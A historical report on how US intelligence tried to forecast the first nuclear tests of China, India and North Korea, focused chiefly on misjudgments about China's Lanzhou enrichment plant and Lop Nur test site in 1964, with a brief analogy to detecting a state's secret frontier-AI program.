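# Intelligence warning before the nuclear tests of China in 1964, India in 1974 and North Korea in 2006, and what it implies for detecting a secret AI program

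## The three tests and what counts as a warning

Since the 1940s, governments have tried to predict when another state will explode its first nuclear device. A government that knows in advance can press the state to stop, reassure its own allies, or at least prepare a public statement. China in 1964, India in 1974 and North Korea in 2006 are useful to compare because each had earlier received nuclear training and equipment from abroad, so outsiders knew a good deal about where each program had started.

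China fired its device on 16 October 1964, on top of a 102-metre steel tower at Lop Nur in the western region of Xinjiang. *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008) gives the yield as 22 kilotons, the energy of 22,000 tons of TNT. Thomas Reed, a former US weapon scientist, drew on what Chinese scientists had told American visitors. The US Air Force Technical Applications Center, which monitored foreign tests, estimated the yield at about 19 kilotons from its own recordings.

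The program began with Soviet help. Moscow signed a formal agreement in August 1956 and sent experts and equipment, some of it for a uranium plant at Lanzhou. In June 1959 it refused to supply a model atomic bomb, and in August 1960 it withdrew all its experts with the plant still unfinished, as Zhang recounts in *China’s Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2017). Reed dates the break to 20 June 1959, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave formal notice. The Chinese also dated it to that month, and named their first device 596 after the year and month. In late 1959 the ministry in charge sped up construction at Lanzhou so that its people could learn as much as possible from the Soviet experts before they left.

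India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, at the bottom of a 107-metre shaft at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, the kind engineers might use for excavation, although such an explosion is technically no different from a weapon test. India claimed a yield of 12 kilotons. The Federation of American Scientists cites reports that US intelligence estimated 4 to 6 kilotons. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, P.K. Iyengar, second-in-command of the test program, later gave a figure of 8 to 10.

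The plutonium in the device came from a research reactor that Canada had given India. Under the April 1956 agreement, as summarized alongside *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India was to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and Canada was to send technical experts and train Indian staff. The United States provided the heavy water that the reactor needed and let Indian scientists study at American nuclear laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (2006). On the day of the test, Schneider (1974), a State Department official, set out the American complaint in the cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion*: India had promised to use the heavy water for peaceful research, and Washington had told it in 1970 that peaceful explosives did not qualify. India disagreed with that reading. Unlike China, India still had foreign help when it tested, and it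 used that help for a purpose the suppliers had ruled out.

North Korea announced an underground test on 9 October 2006. A week later the US Director of National Intelligence confirmed a nuclear explosion of less than one kiloton near P'unggye, the site now usually called Punggye-ri, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Test*. Soviet help had begun decades earlier. The Soviet Union signed two agreements on nuclear research with North Korea in 1956 and began training its scientists at Dubna, near Moscow, according to Mansourov's *The Origins, Evolution, and Current Politics of the North Korean Nuclear Program* (1995). In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a research reactor at Yongbyon. Several hundred North Koreans studied in Soviet universities and nuclear centres, and by the 1970s they were ready to run a program without outside help, according to the Nautilus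 Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055*.

| | China | India | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 October 1964 | 18 May 1974 | 9 October 2006 |
| Place | Lop Nur, on a tower | Pokhran, in a shaft | Punggye-ri, underground |
| Yield | 22 kilotons (US estimate: 19) | 12 kilotons claimed; other figures run from 4 to 10 | Under 1 kiloton |
| Material | Enriched uranium | Plutonium | Plutonium, by press accounts of US findings |
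| Foreign help | Soviet experts and enrichment equipment | Canadian reactor, US heavy water | Soviet training and research reactor |
| What became of it | Withdrawn by August 1960 | Used against the suppliers' terms | Staff able to work alone by the 1970s |

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Obtaining it is usually the slowest and most expensive part of building a first bomb.

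Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor. While the reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers then take out the used fuel, let it cool, dissolve it and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. India made its plutonium this way, using the Canadian reactor and a reprocessing plant, both at Trombay, near Bombay.

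The other route starts from natural uranium, of which only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, to around 90 percent for a weapon. Chemists first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. A gaseous diffusion plant pumps this gas through porous membranes, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each pass enriches the uranium very little, so the plant repeats the step through a long chain of units, called a cascade, and uses a great deal of electricity. Centrifuges enrich the gas by spinning it, and need far less power and floor space.

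China almost did not pursue uranium enrichment. Its delegation went to Moscow in 1956 without a request for an enrichment plant, according to Zhang, because of the investment and power such a plant would need. The delegates changed their minds during the talks. The Soviet side was surprised, and after two days' thought it offered them diffusion equipment it had just retired. When the Soviet experts left, the Lanzhou enrichment plant was much further along than China's first plutonium reactor, so the ministry suspended work on the reactor and put Lanzhou first. The reactor did not start up until October 1966, two years after the test.

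Reactors and diffusion plants are large, take years to build and are hard to hide from overhead cameras. When CSIS, a Washington research institute, went back to early American satellite photographs, it found the Soviet-supplied reactor at Yongbyon under construction in images from July 1964 and August 1965. But a photograph of a building does not always reveal its purpose. In April 1962 the CIA had pictures of Chinese nuclear sites but did not know that the installation at Lanzhou was a diffusion plant, as Burr and Richelson point out in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001).

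Other steps leave almost nothing to photograph. Moscow had refused to share the technology for making uranium hexafluoride, so Chinese chemists made the first 18.5 tons at a research institute in a suburb of Beijing, using two simple stoves, each two metres high and less than half a metre across. China made its first bomb core in a workshop. Design work happens on paper and in small explosive trials. A test tower in a desert is visible from above, but a test shaft or tunnel may look like a mine. State Department analysts wrote in January 1972 that India could easily test a device in a place such as an abandoned mine, where it would be hard to discover, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

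The visible steps are mostly the early ones, which show, often years ahead, that a state is acquiring the means to make a bomb. The last steps before a test are smaller and quicker, and a careful government can carry them out indoors or underground.

### How an estimate is made and worded

An intelligence estimate begins with a list of questions. In June 1961 the State Department sent its posts in South Asia and Europe a list about India drawn up by the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a body of several US agencies. In March 1966 it asked the embassy in New Delhi to report, among other things, any activity in remote areas that might be test site construction. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006) includes both requests. Answers to such questions come from informants, published material, intercepted communications and overhead imagery (photographs from satellites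 or high-flying aircraft).

Analysts in each agency study this material and write their own papers. On the largest questions, the agencies also agree on a joint text called a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), or a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) if a single question is urgent. The SNIE on India of 3 August 1972 came out four weeks after Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security assistant, asked the agencies to study what an Indian test would mean for the United States.

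Agencies may still disagree in a joint estimate. In the estimate of December 1960, China "could" test during 1963, while Air Force intelligence thought that a test "may occur in late 1961". Both dates were too early. The word "could" refers to what China's factories and laboratories would allow, but a busy reader will easily take it for a prediction.

Words for probability cause a similar difficulty. The estimate of August 1972 put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even". The officials who reviewed it after the explosion thought the evidence had justified 60-40 in favour. Probably no president would have acted differently on 60-40 odds than on even ones. Policymakers need a judgment firm enough to justify action and some idea of how soon a test might come.

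In this report, a warning is a judgment that a test is likely, with some indication of when, and it must reach someone who can act on it before the test. A paper showing that a state could build a bomb within a year is useful but isn't a warning, and neither is a correct guess that stays in an embassy's files.

A warning can also be wrong. False alarms use up attention and make the next warning easier to dismiss. They are hard to count, however, because a good warning may prevent the test it predicts and then look like a false alarm. In 1995, for example, American satellites picked up Indian preparations for a second test, and India held back after the United States put pressure on it.

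### Four questions

Richelson sorts the American papers on India before 1974 by two questions, whether India could build a nuclear device and how likely it was to do so. Two more questions should be added, when the test will happen and what sort of device to expect, because a government preparing for another country's test also wants to know these.

Physical evidence is most useful for judging whether a country can build a bomb. For India, analysts looked at its atomic energy organizations, uranium and heavy water supplies, reactors, ability to produce plutonium, and the aircraft or missiles that might carry a bomb. But even firm evidence that a country can build a bomb may do little to predict whether or when it will. By December 1965, the CIA believed that India's facilities would let it start developing a weapon whenever it liked, but the test came more than eight years later.

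**Have they decided?** The evidence is what leading politicians and scientists have said and done, what voters want, and what neighbouring countries threaten. One difficulty is that a decision may have no single date. China's decision is fairly easy to date, since in December 1962 the central government approved a first test for 1964, but India's seems to have been made in stages. The historian George Perkovich, quoted by the National Security Archive, conjectures that support in principle was solid by late 1971, that intensive work on the components began in spring 1972, and that the prime minister formally approved final preparations that September. On his dating, an analyst who asked in August 1972 whether India had decided was asking after work on the components had begun but before the prime minister had formally approved final preparations.

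The date of a first test depends on whichever part of the work finishes last, and outsiders may not know which part that is. China's Lanzhou plant produced its first weapon-grade uranium on 14 January 1964, and the first core was ready in May, five months before the explosion. A government that waits for proof of finished bomb material may have less than a year, and perhaps much less, to act.

**With what kind of device?** The type of device determines which buildings are worth watching. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and learned from the debris in the air that it had used uranium. How a government describes its device also matters. In February 1972 the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research expected India to argue that a "peaceful" explosive was consistent with its promises to Canada and the United States. In North Korea's case, the explosion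 did not settle what kind of device it was. Several experts blamed the low yield on imprecise manufacturing, while others wondered whether the device had been a more sophisticated design.

A government can get one of these four answers right and the others wrong, so a forecast that looks good or bad overall often looks different when each answer is judged separately.

The same questions would arise if a state left a joint AI lab, a proposed institution in which several states would develop frontier AI together under shared rules. Frontier AI means models about as capable as the best that exist. The departing state would take trained people and perhaps copies of the models, much as China kept an unfinished plant and whatever its engineers had learned by August 1960. The remaining members would want to know whether it could build frontier models alone, whether its leaders had decided to, how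 soon the models would be ready and what they would be able to do. Unlike a nuclear test, finishing a model causes no explosion, so the members might never get a clear sign that the program had succeeded.

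## China: dating the bomb by estimating its plutonium

Burr and Richelson point out that by the spring of 1961, the State Department's China specialists assumed China would test a nuclear device and wanted to know when. The date was hard to estimate because the United States had few sources inside the program. Analysts therefore started with the slowest step, producing the fissile material. They estimated when China would have enough for one device, added the time needed to build it, and took the result as the earliest date for a test.

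NIE 13-60 of December 1960 gave the first formal date for the bomb, 1963, although Air Force intelligence argued for late 1961. The next estimate, NIE 13-2-62 of 25 April 1962, was based on a full timetable, although the agencies had no evidence of a plutonium reactor in China. The CIA's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) assumed that one existed and worked out when it could have started.

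The analysts began with a plant that China had been building with Soviet help until mid-1960 to make uranium metal, the fuel for such a reactor. If the Chinese finished the plant by the end of that year, they could have started production early in 1961. At 30 tons a month, a rate the analysts took from early Soviet experience, the plant would have produced a 200-ton reactor load by about September. A reactor with that load could have reached full power early in 1962 and produced enough plutonium for one test about a year later. Assembling the device would have taken very little time, so the earliest possible test would have been in early 1963.

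The agencies doubted that China would keep to this timetable, which left no time for serious trouble at any stage. They expected the first test to come after 1963, "perhaps by as much as several years". Two of the armed services disagreed. Air Force intelligence thought that China was putting enough people and industry into the work to test a plutonium device by 1963. Naval intelligence called the timetable "logical in the abstract" but thought that nobody could yet make a reliable estimate, because there was no sign that China was producing fissile material. The Navy's objection was reasonable, because every date after 1960 depended on a reactor that nobody had seen.

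Later that year the State Department asked for another estimate. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, quotes the draft of 14 December 1962 (SNIE 13-6-62), in which the agencies wrote that a test could come "as early as 1963" but was more likely "some years later". The Air Force dissented strongly and predicted a first test in 1963 or 1964, a range that included the true date, October 1964. But it had already predicted late 1961 and then 1963, so it is hard to give it much credit for the third attempt. The board that approved estimates set the draft aside to wait for more evidence, and the agencies never finished it.

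### The reactor at Baotou

In the spring of 1963, high-altitude U-2 aircraft, probably flown by pilots from Taiwan, photographed a heavily guarded installation at Baotou in Inner Mongolia. Analysts identified a small air-cooled reactor there, with buildings that they took to be for separating plutonium and shaping metal. On 1 May, George Denney of the State Department's intelligence bureau told Secretary of State Dean Rusk's staff meeting that the find confirmed earlier estimates that China could set off a small nuclear explosion by the end of 1963. According to Burr, the discovery also encouraged analysts to assume that the first Chinese device would use plutonium, as the first device of every earlier nuclear power had.

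The first estimate to take Baotou into account was NIE 4-63, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, of 28 June 1963. It surveyed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, and the agencies judged that only China had started a weapons program. They thought China might test by early 1964, but considered "late 1964 or beyond" more likely. The CIA approved a fuller text of the estimate for release on 11 February 2026.

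Four weeks later, on 24 July, the agencies explained their reasoning more fully in SNIE 13-2-63, the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963). They could not tell from the photographs whether the reactor was running. If it was, they thought it could not have achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction before early 1962. The fuel would then need a year in the reactor, and cooling it, separating the plutonium and making a device would take another 9 to 12 months. A test using Baotou's plutonium alone was therefore possible in early 1964 at the earliest, or in late 1964 or 1965 if the Chinese ran into "even a normal number of difficulties".

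Many of the people who agreed to these dates thought them too early. The day before the board approved the text, Richard Ewing of the State Department's intelligence bureau called it "the most optimistic plausible view" of China's progress and noted that most agency representatives privately expected slower progress.

New photographs then led analysts to revise their estimate of when the reactor had started. In September 1963, builders were still at work throughout the Baotou site, with substantial construction around the reactor building. By March 1964 they seemed to have finished the major work. In the CIA's special estimate of 26 August 1964, *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion*, the analysts concluded that the reactor had started possibly in late 1963, and more probably in early 1964. They now allowed at least 18 months, and more likely two years, between the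 reactor's start and a device ready for testing.

The analysts gave mid-1965, 18 months after late 1963, as the earliest possible date if Baotou was China's only working production reactor. The more likely figure at each step gives early 1966, two years after early 1964. This calculation was the main reason the August estimate leaned against a test in 1964.

The analysts knew more about Baotou in August 1964 than they had a year earlier, but their forecast was less accurate. Their July 1963 range, "late 1964 or 1965", included the month when China tested. The earliest date in the August 1964 forecast was about eight months after the test.

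The analysts allowed a reasonable time for making plutonium. They thought two years likely, and China took 26 months. According to Zhang, it tested its first plutonium-based weapon in December 1968, after starting up the reactor at Jiuquan in the Gobi Desert that it had postponed in favour of Lanzhou. The analysts' mistake was to base their date for the first bomb on Baotou. Zhang names only Jiuquan and Guangyuan as sites where China produced plutonium for weapons.

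### Why analysts discounted Lanzhou

The uranium for the first bomb came from the diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which the United States had photographed in September 1959. The main building was about 2,000 feet long and looked like a Soviet diffusion plant. By 1963 the agencies were sure of the plant's purpose, but for two reasons they didn't expect a bomb from it soon.

One reason was that diffusion needs a large, steady supply of electricity, and in 1959 analysts could see no such supply to the building. An overflight in February 1962 found no change, and work had stalled at the nearby hydroelectric station that seemed meant to power it. In photographs from March and June 1963, a power line from a thermal plant in Lanzhou looked complete. Workers had also begun to install transformers beside the main building, but photo-interpreters could see only two of a probable 38 in place.

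The other reason was the size of the building. A cascade with more stages can enrich uranium further in a single run, but it takes up more floor space. The analysts calculated that the building could hold enough equipment to make low-enriched uranium, suitable as reactor fuel, but that weapon-grade uranium would need at least twice the floor area. Empty ground inside the security fence looked reserved for a second building. In April 1962, the analysts had thought that Lanzhou was unlikely to produce weapon-grade uranium before 1965. In July 1963, they moved the earliest date to 1966 and called 1968 or 1969 more likely.

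The Chinese record, as Zhang reconstructs it, is very different.

| | At the plant | In American intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1959 | Main building finished, first diffusion units installed | Large building with no visible power supply |
| 1962 | All cascades installed by November | No weapon-grade uranium before 1965 |
| 1963 | First group of cascades started in April | 1966 at the earliest, 1968–1969 more likely |
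| January 1964 | First 90 percent enriched uranium, on the 14th | No new date |
| Summer 1964 | Full operation in July | "Incomplete" in August |
| October 1964 | Its uranium fuels the test on the 16th | Two to three years from operating, on the 17th |

The cascades were indoors, so photographs could not show whether the Chinese had finished installing them. Analysts relied on what they could see outside, mainly power equipment and building work, and both misled them. The first cascades started while the hydroelectric station was unfinished, so the plant must have drawn power from elsewhere. The first bomb also did not need the second building.

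At least one photograph should have made the analysts reconsider. *The Chinese Test* (Hughes, 1964), a report to Rusk from the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, described a picture of Lanzhou taken in September 1963. By then the plant looked from outside as if it was "complete and ready to go". Analysts again decided that it was not operating, using what Hughes called "different but equally reasonable arguments" from those of 1959. They had explained the earlier picture by the lack of power, and when that explanation weakened, they found other grounds for the same conclusion. Hughes also recorded that a minority of the technical experts had never accepted that a single building was too small.

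The agencies did leave room for error, but mostly about the wrong facilities. In July 1963 they wrote that they could not exclude a test "at any time", because China might have a second reactor that nobody had found. In August 1964 they again considered a hidden reactor, perhaps in parts of Sichuan that American cameras had not covered, and the possibility that China had obtained material from abroad. They had photographed only about half of the places where the terrain would suit a reactor. These doubts were sensible, but they concerned sites the analysts had not seen, while the bomb's uranium came from a plant they had been watching for five years.

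Even the explosion did not immediately change their minds. On 17 October 1964, the day after the test, John McCone, the director of Central Intelligence, briefed President Johnson and the National Security Council. According to his *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964), he told them that the suspected uranium plant at Lanzhou was unfinished and that the agency did not expect it to operate for two to three years. In fact, the plant had already been producing weapon-grade uranium for nine months.

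McCone attributed the test to a plutonium bomb. Baotou could make about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, but had probably started too recently to have made enough for a bomb by itself. McCone therefore added a suspected reactor near Yumen, which might make another 30 to 35 kilograms a year. Together they could supply six or seven devices a year, at roughly 6 kilograms each. The Yumen reactor had not appeared to be working in the latest overhead photographs, from February 1964, but McCone suggested that the operators might have shut it down to change the fuel. The suspected reactor was probably the unfinished one at Jiuquan, which is in the same area and of the same type.

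### What the debris showed

Seven acoustic and eleven electromagnetic stations detected the explosion, according to the Air Force Technical Applications Center. Sound waves and ground tremors help scientists estimate an explosion's size, but not identify its fuel. *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (Burr 2000) explains that the Americans needed radioactive debris for that. A bomb consumes only part of its core, and the rest rises with the cloud as fine particles, mixed with the products of the reaction, and drifts downwind. Chemists can separate a collected sample into its elements and measure which isotopes are present.

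Early in the afternoon of 19 October, three days after the test, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told congressional leaders that the Chinese had probably used plutonium. Evidence from the debris cast doubt on that later the same day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). On 20 October, Seaborg told the Cabinet that the device apparently contained uranium-235, "to our surprise". The next day he telephoned McCone with the conclusion, and McCone promised to look into whether the uranium was Soviet or Chinese.

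The design was also a surprise. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another. China's device used implosion, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides. Implosion needs less material but much more precise engineering. Seaborg later described the Chinese device as more sophisticated in design than the Hiroshima bomb.

The source of the uranium mattered because it affected how many more bombs China could make. The agencies had estimated that Baotou could produce enough plutonium for one or two crude weapons a year. If the Soviet Union had given China the uranium, China might have enough for only another one or two devices. If it came from an undiscovered enrichment plant, China could make far more than the agencies had thought. When a CIA officer briefed officials in Taiwan on 23 October, they worried that the uranium meant China's production capacity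 was much greater than first estimated.

On 2 November, Hughes sent Rusk the available explanations but found none of them satisfactory. Experts had re-examined Lanzhou and found ways it might have made the material, assuming that it was China's only enrichment plant and had started about a year before the test. A year seemed very short, though, and the buildings seemed too small for the equipment. Hughes called these explanations "feasible but only just feasible".

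The other possible sources of the uranium were no more plausible. The Soviet Union might have supplied it before the break of 1959, but China had publicly accused the Soviets of refusing to provide even a sample bomb, which made little sense if they had provided the core of one. A second diffusion plant would need about 100 megawatts, which was hard to reconcile with what the Americans knew of the Chinese power grid. Most experts thought centrifuges too difficult. That left electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had abandoned this process as expensive and inefficient, but it can produce small quantities, and Hughes thought that such a facility could escape detection.

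The Pentagon's analysts came closer to the truth three weeks later. In the Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons*, dated 24 November 1964, they still could not rule out a foreign source, but on balance they thought the uranium came from Lanzhou. They agreed that the single building probably held too few stages to make weapon-grade uranium in the ordinary way. But the operators could have worked in batches, collecting partly enriched uranium at the end of the cascade and feeding it through again. This lets a short cascade reach the same enrichment as a longer one, but more slowly. The agency thought this method might yield at least 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year.

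This possibility weakens the floor-area argument. The size of the building limited how far the plant could enrich uranium in one continuous run, but the analysts had treated that as a limit on what the plant could ever produce. One bomb needs only a small amount of material, and a government in a hurry may accept a very inefficient way of making that material.

In the first formal estimate after the test, the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (10 February 1965), the agencies thought it most likely that Lanzhou had only partly enriched the uranium and that an electromagnetic plant had finished the enrichment. They considered a Soviet or other foreign source highly unlikely. The Chinese account does not mention an electromagnetic plant, and Zhang attributes the 90 percent enriched uranium to Lanzhou's diffusion plant itself. By 1972, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated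 that Lanzhou was producing 150 to 330 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year.

### What an estimate of material can settle

Analysts can use a plutonium estimate to set the earliest date for a bomb made by a route they know about. If China's only plutonium came from a reactor that started in late 1963, China could not have tested a plutonium bomb before about mid-1965, and nothing that happened at Lop Nur contradicts this.

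To turn this into a limit for the whole country, analysts have to compare every route and take the earliest date. If they wrongly judge one route to be slow, the forecast can be wrong however carefully they have studied the others. The agencies had a usable rule for uranium. In April 1962 they wrote that China could test a uranium device within about a year of starting up a plant to produce the material. That rule, counted from Lanzhou's first weapon-grade uranium, gives a test by about January 1965, three months after the real one. They never applied it because they did not believe the plant was running, and more photographs of Baotou could not have corrected that mistake.

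## China: photographs of the test site and the public forecast of September 1964

Photographs of an installation near Lop Nur gave the agencies a chance to notice their mistake about China's bomb material. They had watched the installation for two or three years without being sure of its purpose. A photograph from April 1964 showed a tower there, and satellite images from 6 to 9 August showed much new construction around the tower. In the special estimate of 26 August (SNIE 13-4-64), published by the CIA, the agencies said they were "now convinced" that the installation was a nuclear test site.

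The tower was 325 feet high. Disturbed ground around it formed about 60 percent of a circle 19,600 feet (roughly six kilometres) across. Workers were building bunkers near the tower and preparing positions for instruments. In a nuclear test, the tower holds the device above the ground, and the bunkers protect the equipment that records the explosion. Few other activities would need all of these features grouped around a single point in an empty desert. From the layout, the agencies thought China planned to measure both how well the device worked and how the blast affected things nearby.

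They judged from the site's outward appearance and the apparent pace of construction that it could be ready in "two months or so". The released text omits a line and a half just before this judgment, so they may have had other evidence too. Their reading of the photographs was very good. Their estimate of the tower's height converts to 99 metres, and the Chinese figure is 102. Two months from the date of the images was early October, and China tested ten weeks after the first image.

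### A nearly finished site and no known material

The agencies expected the site to be ready in about October 1964, but they calculated from the Baotou reactor that China could not have a device before mid-1965. They admitted it was "incongruous" to bring a site so far along without a device nearly ready to test. They added that engineers have good technical reasons to wait until the last few weeks before a test to install many of the instruments. They could not tell from the photographs whether the Chinese had reached that stage. They thought it unlikely, mainly because heavy construction was still going on, but accepted that the final preparations could take place that autumn.

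They explained the mismatch in two ways. First, they wrote, large Chinese programs often progressed unevenly, and the weapons program already had. The Lanzhou plant seemed to be behind schedule, while a possible weapons complex near Koko Nor, a lake in western China, looked larger and more elaborate than China's abilities warranted. Second, Lop Nur was extremely remote, with poor transport and few qualified scientists to send there. The leadership would not want trouble at the site to delay the first test even briefly, so it might well have started building early.

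The agencies concluded that, on balance, the test would come "sometime after the end of 1964". They added that the evidence did not allow much confidence and that they could not rule out an earlier test. The CIA's approved copy lists the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the material for American bombs, as abstaining, but the version the State Department later printed mentions only an abstention by the FBI. According to a footnote, a fuller estimate of the Chinese program would follow in October.

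The site's remoteness reasonably explains why China would start work there early, but it is a less convincing reason for finishing early. By the agencies' own dates, a completed tower and its bunkers would have stood in the desert for at least eight months, and more probably for over a year.

The agencies' conclusion depended on how often China built things long before it needed them, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Imagine 100 countries in China's position, 20 of which have bomb material that nobody has found. Perhaps 18 of those 20 would have a nearly finished test site. Suppose one in five of the other 80 also built its site that early, which adds 16 more. An analyst who saw a nearly finished site should then expect hidden material in 18 cases out of 34, or slightly more than half. If half of the 80 built early, the figure would fall to 18 in 58, or 31 percent. The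 agencies could therefore reasonably lean against a test in 1964 only if they had good grounds for thinking that China often built early.

The agencies had poor grounds for this view. Their main example of a facility running late was Lanzhou, which was in full operation by August 1964. Their mistake about that plant made bomb material look scarce and also made an early test site look normal for China. Koko Nor was an equally weak example, because a large weapons complex and a nearly finished test site could both have been signs that China was close to having a bomb. The agencies instead treated each as a separate case of overbuilding, because their estimate of bomb material ruled out the simpler explanation.

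The analysts set out the contradiction openly, and a careful reader of the estimate would have known that a test in the autumn was possible. But they trusted a long chain of assumptions over what the photographs showed directly. Burr calls the estimate hedged, with plenty of "saving" language. The word "saving" came from Richard Ewing of the State Department, who had complained a year earlier that a paragraph in another China estimate seemed to be there so that the agencies could later claim to have given a warning.

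### Seven weeks of disagreement

On 11 September, the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson asked Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, when Moscow expected a Chinese test. According to Burr, Dobrynin replied "without hesitation" that China could test at almost any time. Secretary of State Rusk passed the remark to CIA director McCone the next day. Rusk noted that it differed from what the Soviet foreign minister had said earlier.

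The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1964) of 19 September, a daily digest for the president and other senior officials, responded to the Soviet view. It repeated that China would not have enough material until after 1964, unless it had an undiscovered reactor. It discounted Moscow's opinion because the Soviets had known the Chinese program in detail until 1960 but, by their own admission, had not kept well informed since.

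That was a sensible point, but old information can still be useful. Soviet engineers had equipped the Lanzhou plant, so Moscow probably understood better than Washington what the plant could produce once the Chinese finished it. Dobrynin may have based his remark on this knowledge, or he may have made it for political reasons or because he had read the same speeches as everyone else.

McCone seems to have moved away from the August estimate, although he had submitted it. In mid-September he briefed the heads of eight Western European governments. By his own account, he told them to expect a test within 30 to 60 days because the site was nearly complete. That period began in mid-October, almost exactly when China tested. The figure is uncertain because it comes from a memorandum that McCone dictated the day after the explosion. But the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep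 China Nuclear-Free*, a later account based on declassified papers, also says he told Western European leaders to expect a test. If his memory was right, the director gave European leaders one forecast in the same month that his agency gave the White House another. He had no better photographs of Baotou or Lanzhou than his analysts did, but he gave more weight to the test site.

At the State Department, the China specialist Allen Whiting also expected a test soon. Burr describes Whiting's analysis as confident and thinks it partly explains why the department was discussing the possibility so seriously by late September. Dobrynin's remark may also have contributed. Some officials thought China might choose 1 October, the fifteenth anniversary of Communist rule.

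On 29 September the department released a statement by Rusk, who said that a Chinese explosion "might occur in the near future". He promised that if it did, the United States would know and would make the information public. According to *Rusk Predicts Nuclear Explosion by Communist China* (1964), a news story from the next day, he also pointed out that a first device was not a stockpile. Speaking on background, the department's spokesman went a little further, telling reporters it was "quite possible" that an explosion could come at any time.

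Taken literally, Rusk did not contradict the August estimate. The agencies had written that a test "may occur" before the end of the year, and Rusk said that one "might". But he left out the agencies' view that a test by then was less likely than not. By a strict standard his statement was barely a warning, since he never called a test likely. Most people would still have come away expecting one soon, and China carried one out 17 days later.

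Reporters took the statement as a new forecast. Sources quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Chinese A-Blast Expected Soon* said that officials had decided only in recent days that China could test much earlier than they had thought. According to the same dispatch, The New York Times attributed the information to other governments, satellites and U-2 flights by pilots from Taiwan. The French newspaper Figaro reported that some French experts would not be surprised if China had exploded a device several months earlier.

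The State Department's *The Staff Meeting* (1964) records that on 30 September, intelligence chief Thomas Hughes told colleagues that the intelligence community "still estimates" that no explosion would occur on 1 October. None did, but China tested later that year, contrary to the agencies' formal estimate.

China's own hints in October were confusing. The State Department's *The Staff Meeting* (1964) records Hughes saying on 9 October that the Chinese had passed out reports of a test "either before or after the end of October", which could mean any date. The New Zealand Press Association's *China Leaks News Of Bomb Test* reported that China had told friendly African and Asian governments to expect a test sometime after the end of the month, which meant November at the earliest. On 12 October, according to the State Department's *The Secretary's Staff Meeting* (1964), the Chinese were "going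 to some lengths" to deny that they had told anyone. They tested on 16 October.

The CIA's scientific intelligence office finally revised its forecast on 15 October, the day before China's test. *Other Reports*, an index of declassified papers, lists the memorandum as "Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test", sent by Chamberlain, the assistant director for scientific intelligence, to Carter, McCone's deputy. The new forecast, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, was for a test "sometime within the next six to eight months". The office had studied Baotou again and decided that the reactor might have been running longer than it had thought, so China might already have enough material.

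The test came the next day, which was within the forecast range of six to eight months, so the forecast was not strictly wrong. It was also the first time the agency's scientists had resolved the August contradiction by doubting their estimate of the material instead of looking for another explanation for the test site. But they assumed an earlier start at Baotou instead of Lanzhou. Two days later, McCone told President Johnson in a briefing that an earlier start at Baotou was unlikely, and he looked for another source of the missing plutonium.

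McCone told the president that just before the explosion his agency had noticed a halt to all aviation in the area and unusual weather sampling. Both make sense as preparations for a test, since planners need to keep aircraft away and know where the wind will carry the debris. His memorandum does not make clear whether anyone understood these signs in time to report them as a warning.

### Why Rusk spoke

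Rusk's statement was the last step in a plan the State Department had begun two years earlier. In September 1962 he had approved a program to influence opinion abroad, especially in Asia, before China tested. Officials worried that frightened governments might seek an accommodation with Beijing, which would weaken American influence. According to Burr and Richelson, the program had a covert part, in which CIA officers were to write articles that foreign newspapers could print without naming an American source. In July 1964 the department asked its embassies across Asia what local officials knew about a possible test and what further material the embassies needed.

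On 26 September, Walt Rostow, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, sent Rusk a plan for handling a test on or about 1 October (Rostow 1964, *The Handling of a Possible Chinese Communist Nuclear Test*). He proposed that a senior figure say in a speech that the United States was anticipating a test. Officials would then remind reporters that the 1 October anniversary was a possible date, without committing themselves to it. Embassies would tell their host governments the same thing and ask how they planned to react. Rostow also wanted a statement ready for the day of the test, and every agency to describe the bomb's importance in the same terms. He was worried about the Pentagon, where some officials were preparing to call China's future stockpile a growing threat to all nations.

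The plan was for someone other than Rusk to give a speech, but CBS reported first that a test was coming. On September 29, the State Department's spokesman released a statement by Rusk instead.

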